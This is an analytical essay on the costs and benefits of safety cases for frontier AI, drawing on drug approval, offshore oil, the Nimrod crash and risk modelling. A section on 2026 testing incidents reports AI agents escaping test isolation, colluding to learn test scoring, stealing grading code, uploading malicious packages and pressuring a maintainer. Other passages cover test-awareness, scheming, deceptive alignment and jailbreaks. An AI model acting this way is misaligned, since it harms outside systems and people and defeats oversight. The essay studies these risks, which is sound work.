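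NuScale's experience also suggests that reuse saves time. The US nuclear regulator took almost three and a half years to review the company's first design, but less than two to review a more powerful version.

AI models may change too much for developers to save as much as that. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend occasional thorough checks of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, and separate reviews when the company releases a model or has a serious incident. A developer could therefore reuse much of what it has written about its procedures, but it would need new evidence about what each model can do.

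Tests may also need replacing, although IFP expects them to last for many years without major updates. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that models can now recognise some tests, which makes it hard for evaluators to know how the models would behave in normal use.

### What a month's delay costs

Much of an assessment can be done while the developer is still building the model, so it need not delay the release, although some tests need a nearly finished version. For GPT-5, the longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside tester before release was between two and three weeks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). More thorough reviews would take longer. Of the four levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, the lightest takes a few weeks, the second takes months and the upper two take years,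 according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $5 billion a month, roughly the scale of a leading company in late 2026. A new model would add 10%, or $500 million a month, and cost $250 million a month to run. Users would value the improvement at $1 billion a month. All of these figures except the developer's revenue are invented.

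If there is no alternative, a month's delay costs the developer $250 million in profit. Users lose $500 million, the difference between what the improvement is worth to them and what they would have paid. The total loss to society is $750 million, which is more than the developer's lost revenue.

Now suppose a rival already sells a model that provides 80% of the same improvement at the same price and running cost. If the users switch to it, the rival gains the profit that the developer loses. The users lose only the remaining 20% of the improvement, worth $200 million.

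| Alternative during the month | Developer's lost profit | Rival's extra profit | Users' loss | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250 million | $0 | $500 million | $750 million |
| A rival with 80% of the improvement | $250 million | $250 million | $200 million | $200 million |

In the second case, the developer loses $500 million in revenue, two and a half times what society loses. If the rival's model were just as good, society would lose almost nothing, however much the developer lost. The developer would still have good reason to oppose the delay, since some customers might never come back.

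However, a rule that held up every developer would also take away the alternative. If all the leading companies had to wait for the same small group of reviewers, the loss could be closer to the first case. Users also lose more when the delayed model can do something no other model can. Delay could also reduce safety, for example if a model that finds security flaws arrives too late for companies to fix them before an attack.

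Even with a rival available, a delay of two to three weeks would cost society roughly $90 million to $140 million in this example, at least nine times as much as a $10 million safety case. The earlier worked example allowed $16 million for delay, which would cover less than three days. Using $100 million instead would raise the total upfront cost from $30 million to $114 million, and the harm at which assessing first breaks even from $3 billion to $11.4 billion.

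### Evidence from drug approval

Economists have studied the losses from delay most closely in medicine, beginning with Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). It examined a 1962 US law that required companies to prove a new drug was effective before selling it. The number of new drugs approved each year fell from about 40 before the law to about 16 afterwards. Peltzman estimated that patients lost much more from the missing drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones. Overall, the law cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescription drugs.

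Peltzman's estimate includes drugs that never reached the market as well as those that were delayed. It may also overstate how much of the decline the law caused, since drug research became less productive in Britain too.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues measured the effect of faster review more directly in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008). A 1992 law let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies for reviewing their drugs and use the money to hire more reviewers. Over the following decade, typical review time fell from about two years to about one. Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and drug companies together. They converted this into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, which works out to $100,000 per year.

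They then estimated the harm from drugs that companies had submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to these drugs. Some of the drugs would probably have passed a slower review too, so faster review itself likely caused a smaller loss. On these figures, the gains were at least two and a half times the losses. But the losses are estimates of actual harm to patients, while the gains are sums of money, including company profits, expressed as years of life.

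Drugs are an imperfect comparison for AI. Patients waiting for a drug may have no good substitute, because a patent often keeps close copies off the market for years, whereas users waiting for an AI model can often use a rival's. But companies replace AI models much more quickly than drugs, so a month's delay takes up a larger share of a model's useful life.

AI also poses different risks from drugs. A dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. But criminals can use an AI model to harm people who have never used it, and a single disaster could outweigh the gains from many earlier releases. So a good record for faster drug review is weak evidence about the chance of a rare catastrophe from AI.

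The 1992 law shortened the wait but still required drugs to be tested, so it supports hiring more reviewers rather than skipping the assessment. Hiring more reviewers could also be worthwhile for AI if slow government reviews were holding up releases. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would cost $69 million a year. In the example with a rival, that would pay for itself if it shortened the wait for one model by about ten days.

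## How much harm do safety cases prevent?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much harm safety cases prevent. The best evidence comes from offshore oil, where serious oil and gas leaks fell by at least half after Britain began requiring safety cases in 1992. But disasters are too rare to show whether their risk fell as much, and frontier AI has no comparable record. The earlier worked example assumed that an assessment halves the risk, which is about the most the evidence supports.

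Even researchers who specialise in safety cases describe the evidence for their value as poor. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins explain in *Safety Cases* that this evidence is hard to improve because companies publish few safety cases, often can't share their data, and won't pay to assure the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. They also point out that the money for a safety case is likely to come out of other safety work. A safety case could therefore reduce risk and still be a poor choice if the same money would have reduced risk more elsewhere.

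### Offshore disasters before and after 1992

In 1980 the drilling rig Alexander Kielland capsized in Norwegian waters, killing 123 people. In 1988 a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform off Scotland, killed 167. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into Piper Alpha, recommended safety cases. Britain introduced them offshore in 1992, and Norway adopted a similar system at about the same time. When Hopkins reviewed the record in 2013, neither country had suffered another disaster on that scale.

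Hopkins quotes Robin Pitblado, a safety expert at the risk management company DNV, who calculated that two disasters in eight years would imply about six in the next 25, but there were none. Pitblado and Hopkins both warn against relying on such small numbers, and the count also depends on what qualifies as a disaster. In 1991 the Norwegian platform Sleipner A sank with nobody on board. It could have killed many people in slightly different circumstances, and including it would change the later total from zero to one.

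As a rough estimate, if two disasters fell at random within 33 years, there would be a 6% chance that both came in the first eight. With Sleipner A included, the chance that at least two of the three came that early would be 15%. These figures make the improvement look too impressive, because the eight-year period begins with one disaster and ends with another. The quiet period also began about four years before Britain required safety cases.

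Safety in the North Sea probably improved after safety cases were introduced, but the record doesn't show by how much. Suppose there would otherwise have been one disaster a decade. The chance of 25 years without any would be 8% if safety cases had no effect, 29% if they halved the risk and 78% if they cut it by nine-tenths. The cause of any improvement is also unclear, because Britain kept detailed safety rules alongside the new safety cases, as Lord Cullen had recommended, and the industry's technology and practices changed over the same period.

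### The European Commission's 50% figure

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the European Commission proposed requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas throughout the EU. It estimated that they would halve the cost of major accidents in countries that did not already use them. On that assumption, the benefits were greater than the costs, but not dramatically so. If the true reduction were much smaller than 50%, the costs could exceed the benefits that the Commission counted. However, the Commission left out some of the costs of an accident, such as a ban on further drilling, so preventing one would be worth more than it assumed.

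The analysis was controversial enough to lead to a special expert review. The review's chair concluded that "none of the analyses is wholly right or wrong" because they depended on different assumptions.

Hopkins traces the 50% to injury statistics. The Commission could not measure a change in major accidents because there had been too few. Companies lost only 17 offshore facilities, excluding helicopters, in the European part of the North Sea between 1970 and 2007. The Commission instead noted that the rate of injuries and deaths among British offshore workers had halved. It cautiously credited safety cases for this, then assumed that the risk of a major accident had halved too.

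Injury rates are a poor guide to that risk because most injuries have different causes from disasters. A company can prevent falls and crushed fingers with better training and equipment without checking whether a gas leak could reach a flame. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, served on the panel that investigated BP's safety culture after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. In her testimony, published by the MIT Energy Initiative as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she warns that managers can see injuries falling and believe the whole system is getting safer when it is getting more dangerous. Hopkins notes that companies often have very low injury rates before a major accident, and he calls the 50% prediction "largely a guess".

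### Leaks, onshore sites and Norway

Leaks of oil and gas are a better indicator, since a leak can be the first step towards an explosion. In Britain, major and significant leaks fell by at least 50% after 1992, though the decline levelled off in about 2006. Smaller leaks showed no consistent trend. Hopkins concludes that the risk of a major accident probably fell, but he doesn't claim that it fell by half. A leak causes a disaster only if other protections also fail, and those may not have improved by the same amount.

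The evidence from onshore sites is weaker. In 1999, Britain began requiring safety cases for sites with large quantities of dangerous substances. A 2006 report for the safety regulator compared major accidents before and after the change and found no direct evidence that the risk had fallen. The researchers did not expect to find such evidence because the accidents were so rare, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or none.

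Hopkins also compares Norway with the United States, which did not require safety cases offshore. From 2007 to 2009, Norway had lower rates of fires, collisions, losses of well control and deaths. Its reported injury rate was about twice as high, perhaps because Norwegian companies reported more of their injuries, so using injuries to measure disaster risk would have made Norway look more dangerous. Three years of data from two countries can't separate the effect of safety cases from differences in equipment, working conditions or culture.

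People who work with safety cases generally think they help. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes a 2003 study by the consultants Vectra, which found good support for the view that British offshore safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Opinions were more divided on whether safety cases improved the wider safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Wilkinson helped develop the British system as a regulator, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the study suggests a safety case could prevent harm by making a company look for dangers it had never considered.

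### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The danger came from design decisions made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. A safety case finished in 2005 should have led to the danger being removed.

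The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures by all three organisations involved:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. It listed the fire danger as Hazard H73 but never properly assessed it. It left 40% of all hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many remained.
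- The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later rated H73 as "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They still assumed this after a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, during the work.

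Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. The method had even listed the right hazard, but the paperwork gave people a reason to stop worrying about a danger nobody had dealt with. In that respect, it may have been worse than no safety case.

The same problems affected other military safety cases. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, complains that they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Outside consultants often wrote them without ever examining the aircraft or vehicle. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew it had a safety case. A witness at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made a similar criticism, saying that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening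 on the ground.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended making them shorter, giving operators a major part in writing them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming a system is safe. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA, still describes safety cases as good practice in *MASSC Issue 3*.

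The Nimrod crash can't show how often safety cases fail, because investigators study safety cases after disasters and have nothing to investigate when a safety case prevents an accident.

### Looking for evidence of safety

In her slides for a talk, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues that the task of proving a system safe leads people to concentrate on evidence that it is. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence for a conclusion one already favours. She adds that someone can always produce an argument for safety, whether or not the system is safe. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

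However, Leveson's slides misstate the Nimrod inquiry's findings by overstating the role of safety cases. She writes that the inquiry held the use of safety cases primarily responsible for the accident, but it blamed a badly made safety case, along with old design flaws, budget cuts and years of reorganisation.

Leveson prefers to look for ways a system could fail, starting while engineers are still designing it. Her method is STPA, the hazard analysis that Mylius applied to an AI agent. When analysts used it to look for ways an American missile defence system could launch by accident, they found so many that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as intended, so a search for broken parts would have missed them. This is good evidence that looking for failures can find serious problems. But it doesn't prove that a safety case's argument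 is useless, because the developers of a safety case can do the same search and use its results.

Leveson also points to SUBSAFE, the safety programme the US Navy created after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. She says the Navy lost a submarine every two or three years before the programme and has lost none since, although the Scorpion, which the Navy had not yet certified under the programme, sank in 1968. Wilkinson replies that a navy with a few types of submarine can write detailed rules for all of them, whereas offshore platforms differ too much. He also notes that Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, gives no source for her claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases.

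Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a danger and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each safety case rigorously. But independent review works only if the reviewers do the job, and the Nimrod nominally had an independent adviser. A regulator that employs its own experts and can refuse permission is in a stronger position than an adviser whose customer wants the work finished.

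Reviewers also tend to get involved late. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends challenging the argument throughout its development by recording "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be wrong. For example, a defeater for the claim that a model cannot help attackers might be that the tests used weak prompts. The developer then has to answer that doubt with new evidence or change the claim. They can also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe.

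*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division of work for AI. Developers would make the strongest argument they could for safety, and a separate group would look for gaps in it. This accepts that developers will be biased and gives the other group the opposite goal.

Engineers have used defeaters on real systems (*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 2024), but this does not show how many accidents defeaters prevent. The practice is also still immature, as people describe defeaters inconsistently and reviewers have trouble checking them (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, *Defeater Cards*, 2026). A developer could appear thorough by listing many weak objections and answering them all.

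### How much carries over to frontier AI?

Researchers often justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this reasoning works only if AI developers adopt the methods those industries use. If a developer only tests a finished model and writes an argument for releasing it, the record from offshore oil is weak evidence of how much harm the document will prevent.

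One difficulty is deciding which dangers a safety case should cover. Offshore engineers know that escaping gas can explode, and they have decades of accidents to study, but AI developers have no agreed list of hazards. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that pursues a goal its makers specified wrongly. Some researchers would include this in a safety case only if it could cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. It's unclear who should set that threshold, or what a developer should do about the same fault when it would do less harm.

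Engineers in older industries can also check a design against detailed standards, which frontier AI mostly lacks. Feakins and colleagues doubt that many of the numerical methods used elsewhere will work for systems as complex and unpredictable as large AI models. They are more optimistic about basic practices, such as logging every known hazard and recording who accepted the remaining risk. Their example safety case covers two dangers. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its makers did not intend. The other is a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, the example combines evidence from development, release and later monitoring. It's an illustration, and they haven't tested whether it would find problems that current methods miss.

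Specific safeguards can greatly improve test results. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which used a training method to reduce scheming, or covert pursuit of unintended goals, from over 10% to under 1%. But as with gas leaks, a fall in scheming in tests may not reduce the risk of a catastrophe by the same proportion.

Confirmation bias could be a bigger problem in AI than offshore, because the leading AI companies mostly write, review and approve their own safety documents. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". That mistake is the kind people make when they are looking for reassurance, though it could also have been carelessness. METR caught it as an outside reviewer, which supports Wilkinson's argument for independent challenge.

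### A range for the reduction in risk

A reasonable range for how much safety cases would reduce harm from frontier AI is from zero to about 50%. The lower end represents a safety case like the Nimrod's, which changes nothing about the system. A safety case could even increase harm by creating false confidence. The upper end is based on the fall in serious offshore leaks under a regulator that could refuse permission. The reduction could be larger, which would be consistent with the absence of offshore disasters, but nobody has measured it.

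The amount of harm prevented depends largely on how many safety cases are thorough. Suppose a thorough one halves the risk and one done only as a formality has no effect. The table applies these assumptions to the earlier example, in which the system has a 2% chance of causing harm. It uses both estimates of the upfront cost: $30 million, and $114 million if the delay is more expensive.

| Share of safety cases that are thorough | Average reduction in risk | Break-even harm if assessment costs $30 million | Break-even harm if assessment costs $114 million |
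|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | $3 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Half | 25% | $6 billion | $22.8 billion |
| One in five | 10% | $15 billion | $57 billion |

Stricter review could therefore be well worth paying for. If the harm would be $10 billion and only one safety case in five is thorough, the average safety case prevents $20 million of expected harm, which is less than even the lower cost. If stricter reviewers raised the thorough share to half, the average would rise to $50 million, so it would be worth paying them up to $30 million more per case.

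## How well can the harm from an AI system be estimated?

Nobody can estimate the harm from a frontier AI system precisely enough to use a single figure in the break-even inequality. Estimates of p0, the probability of harm without an assessment, and of H, the size of that harm, could each be wrong by a factor of ten. But a rough estimate is sometimes enough, because the decision depends only on whether the risk is above or below the break-even point.

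Researchers have tried modelling a single threat in detail, asking insurers to price hypothetical disasters, and calculating how large a risk must be to justify the cost of a precaution.

### Modelling one threat step by step

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a hypothetical AI assistant adds to the risk that amateurs cause a large-scale disaster. The assistant could give them real help if it had no safeguards, so its developer has to show that getting past the safeguards takes so long that few people would succeed.

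Experts on the threat estimate how many people try to cause the harm each year, how long they are willing to spend and how much damage a successful attempt would do. They also estimate the chance of success after a given amount of time, both without an AI assistant and with one that has no safeguards.

The developer then measures the safeguards. It pays a red team to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each member takes. Graders score every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give. Banning the red team's accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer leaves them open and adds the delay each ban would have caused to the recorded times. Another team measures that delay by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

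The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success. The assistant's "uplift" is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

The calculation treats safeguards as a loss of the time people spend evading them. If people spend two hours evading safeguards for every hour of useful help, they get only as far in three months as they would in one month with an unprotected assistant. The figures in the table are invented.

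| Time spent | Share of people | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With a protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 15% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Average | | 0.065% | 0.48% | 0.09% |

If there are 50 attempts a year and each success does $2 billion of damage, the expected annual damage is $65 million with no assistant, $480 million with an assistant that has no safeguards, and $90 million with one that has them. The assistant with safeguards therefore adds $25 million a year to the expected damage, and the safeguards prevent $390 million a year.

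The red team's results support only part of this estimate. The number of attempts and the damage per success come from expert judgement, and the risk is proportional to both. If there were five attempts a year instead of 50, the uplift would be $2.5 million, and testing the safeguards would not reveal the error in the assumed number of attempts.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" and accept that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it treats every attempt as independent, although one person could copy another's method. They argue that a developer can make each assumption conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This works for showing that a risk is below a fixed limit, but in the break-even inequality, an exaggerated p0 makes an assessment look more valuable than it is. Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly conservative estimates could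 burden companies with false alarms.

Safeguards can fail suddenly after release if someone finds a universal jailbreak, a simple way of rewording any request so that the assistant answers as if it had no safeguards. In one simulation, the risk passed the limit three months after such a failure, because even a successful attempt to cause harm took a long time. A developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within one month would have acted soon enough.

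The same response could be far too slow for a cyberattack that takes hours or days. Clymer and colleagues leave threats this fast as an open problem. Their method is also harder to use when there are many ways to cause the same harm, because the red team's requests have to represent all of them.

### Disasters priced by underwriters

A step-by-step model is useful only if someone has thought of the threat. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that identifying threats is the main difficulty with frontier AI. A drug regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs to treat. Nobody has a list of possible AI disasters that are understood this well, and people tend to expect future disasters to resemble past ones.

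Under one proposal, one group would write detailed stories about possible disasters, including the causes and anything that might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would then estimate how likely each disaster is and how much it would cost. The groups would work independently and repeat the exercise to identify more disasters that no one had yet imagined. Decision-makers would combine the results.

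The simplest version of the mathematics comes from insurance. Disasters happen at random, N(t) of them by time t, and each causes a loss Z. The total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

If the size of a loss doesn't depend on how often disasters happen, the expected annual loss is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by the average loss per disaster. A disaster that happens once every 50 years and costs $10 billion on average has an expected cost of $200 million a year.

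The US government already runs a similar exercise for terrorism, and Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) would like it to do the same for AI. Every year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what they and the government would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers must take part. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Losses in one modelled attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, about as much as one safety case for a leading AI model.

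This exercise estimates H but not p0, because insurers estimate the losses from an attack that the Treasury tells them to assume. It also leaves out losses that no policy covers. *Dark Speculation* asks underwriters for the probability as well, which is much harder to check. An insurer may not find out for decades that it misjudged the chance of an AI disaster, whereas it soon learns from claims if it has underpriced car insurance.

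Detailed scenarios are also hard to generalize from. An earlier exercise considered a radioactive car bomb at one street corner in Atlanta, which is extremely unlikely. To use the estimate for policy, someone must decide how many similar attacks the scenario represents, and that decision could change the total more than the underwriters' work does.

Critics might also object that an AI disaster, unlike most terrorist attacks, could spread across the world and set off others. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers already study the damage from cyberattacks and biological weapons, whether or not AI is involved, and that terrorism insurance is now a thriving market even though terrorism seemed uninsurable in 2001. Their reply is convincing about the cost of familiar kinds of damage but weaker about the probability, since AI could change how many people can cause that damage.

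### Working backwards from the cost

A decision-maker can avoid estimating p0 directly by asking how high it would have to be for an assessment to pay. Rearranging the inequality gives the break-even reduction in risk:

p0 − p1 = (A + D + F) ÷ (H + L).

If an assessment halves the risk, p0 must be at least twice this figure. The table uses both earlier estimates of the upfront cost, $30 million and $114 million. The harms include one real loss and one modelled loss. In 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and cost about $13 billion, according to *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026). The $240 billion loss comes from the modelled attack on nuclear plants.

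| Total harm, including the cost of responding | Break-even p0 if assessment costs $30 million | Break-even p0 if assessment costs $114 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 6% | 23% |
| $13 billion | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| $240 billion | 0.025% | 0.1% |

Someone who thinks a model has at least a 5% chance of causing another loss like CrowdStrike's should want the assessment at either price, while someone who puts the chance at one in 1,000 or less should want it at neither. People don't need to agree on an exact probability, only on whether it is above or below the figure in the table.

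Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, use this kind of reasoning. In *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025), according to RAND, Jackson and Frelinger ask what must be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI disasters to justify the costs. They based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, and the costs ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more, according to Jackson.

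The other study, from March 2026, is about a major national investment in research on making AI trustworthy. It tests whether the investment could pay for itself under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a page on a public discussion site. In an invented example, a $10 billion programme that prevented 5% of the losses from AI would break even if those losses would otherwise be $200 billion. Unlike a safety case, research can make many systems safer, so even a small percentage reduction in losses may be worth a lot.

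Working backwards still requires an estimate of H and of how much the precaution would reduce the risk. It also tends to focus attention on one large disaster at a time. Jackson argues that frequent, smaller accidents, such as agents deleting a company's code or leaking sensitive data, could cancel out much of the benefit of AI. Two thousand accidents costing $5 million each would do as much damage as one $10 billion disaster.

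Many of these accidents may be impossible to predict individually. Jackson cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. If that applies to AI agents, a safety case that examines one threat at a time will miss part of the risk.

### The testing incidents of 2026

Real incidents are another way to check these estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* describes how AI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked outside systems in the summer of 2026.

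The largest case began when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

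Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concludes that the models dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, and reports no attempt to hide what they had done.

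In July, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

These incidents are better evidence about p0 than about H. They show that advanced models can attack real systems without anyone asking them to, which many people might have considered too speculative to include in a safety case. But the reported consequences, such as stolen grading code, are hard to convert into dollars, and the damage could have been much worse if the models had used the same abilities against a hospital or a payment network.

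How much of the harm someone can undo depends on who has the stolen information and how quickly anyone notices. OpenAI could restore its settings and delete the grading code from its agents' files, but a criminal who stole the code could keep a copy. A repository can remove a malicious package, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had time to join the attack, which suggests nobody noticed the first ones soon enough to stop the rest.

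Turning the incidents into a probability is difficult too. Six incidents in 100 tests would be alarming, but six in a million might not be. Tests can also differ from normal use. The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), so customers might see fewer attacks. But customers use models far more often than testers do.

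The institute's follow-up tests show two ways a developer could underestimate the risk. One is to rely on the model's answers. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, even though its answers to separate questions often described attacking as harmful. The other is to assume that behaviour in tests will carry over to normal use. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might disappear outside tests.

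All of these incidents happened during testing, so an assessment can cause harm as well as prevent it. The expected cost of a test accident belongs on the left side of the inequality, with the other upfront costs. If a test has a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion accident, it adds $20 million to the $30 million upfront cost in the earlier example. The harm at which assessing first breaks even then rises from $3 billion to $5 billion.

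This is a stronger reason to isolate tests properly than to skip them. Proper isolation would have prevented at least the incidents caused by Anthropic's configuration mistake. A model that attacks outside systems in a test might do the same when a customer uses it, and the test gives its developer a chance to fix the problem first. Test accidents can still lead to large bills, and California has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

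### How a tenfold error changes the decision

In the earlier worked example, p0 is 2%, and a $30 million assessment that halves the risk of a $10 billion harm saves society $70 million overall. If p0 is really 0.2%, the assessment prevents only $10 million of expected harm and society loses $20 million, so a tenfold error in p0 changes whether the assessment is worthwhile.

Wrongly deploying first costs more than wrongly assessing first. Deploying first when p0 is 2% gives up an expected saving of $70 million, while assessing first when p0 is 0.2% wastes $20 million. Someone who considers both values equally likely should assess first, because the average gain is $25 million. Using the geometric mean of the two values, about 0.6%, would suggest that the assessment only just breaks even. That would undervalue it, because the higher probability contributes ten times as much expected harm as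 the lower one.

Errors in H can be even larger. Suppose 99% of accidents cost $100 million and the other 1% cost $1 trillion. The average is about $10.1 billion, almost all of it from the rare disasters. A sample of 50 past accidents would have a 61% chance of including no disasters. The sample average would then be $100 million, about a hundredth of the true figure, and it would look reliable because every accident in the sample had cost the same.

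Past losses can therefore be a poor guide even when the records are complete. But adding a trillion-dollar disaster to the calculation without good evidence can be just as misleading. If one in 10,000 accidents were a disaster of that size, instead of one in 100, the average loss would fall to about $200 million, and 50 accidents are too few to tell which rate is right.

Discussing threats to human survival, the economist Charles Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that society is willing to take "actions that are economically large and meaningful" even if the probability is 1%. The harm is so large that a low probability can justify a great deal of spending. The argument doesn't justify a precaution that barely reduces the risk.

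### Do precise figures mislead?

The argument against using figures at all is that they can make guesses look like measurements. Carpenter and colleagues argue that when nobody can list the possible outcomes, "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning". A regulator might approve a model because its estimated risk is $24 million and the limit is $25 million, even though the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A developer could also adjust a few uncertain assumptions until it got the answer it wanted.

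The usual reply is that a decision implies an estimate of the risk even if nobody writes down a figure. If a regulator lets a company skip a $30 million assessment that would halve the risk of a $13 billion loss, the decision makes economic sense only if p0, the probability of the loss without the assessment, is below about 0.5%. Someone who disagrees can challenge that figure much more easily than a statement that the risk is "acceptable". Clymer and colleagues similarly argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none, but advise caution when a safety case depends heavily on the model's details.

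The reply justifies writing down the assumptions, but it doesn't make them accurate. A range usually shows the uncertainty better than a single figure. In the $10 billion example, an assessment that costs $30 million breaks even when p0 is 0.6%. If p0 plausibly lies between 1% and 10%, the whole range is above that point, so the developer should assess first and doesn't need to settle the exact figure.

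If the range is 0.2% to 2%, the answer depends on the true value, so better evidence could be worth paying for. Suppose again that 0.2% and 2% are equally likely. Learning which is correct would avoid a $20 million loss half the time, so finding out before deciding whether to assess would be worth up to $10 million.

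## Does liability make developers pay for the risks they take?

Liability makes a developer pay for most of the harm it causes if victims can show who was responsible and the developer can afford the damages. In a catastrophe, even a very rich developer might expect to pay for only a few percent of the harm. Where liability works, a court can measure the harm afterwards, so no regulator has to estimate it before a release. The developer still has to judge the risk, but it usually knows its own system best.

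### Shavell's model

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows why the threat of a lawsuit can be too weak to make a company careful. The company spends x on care. The more it spends, the lower the chance of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm h. Society wants the company to choose the x that minimises

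x + p(x)h,

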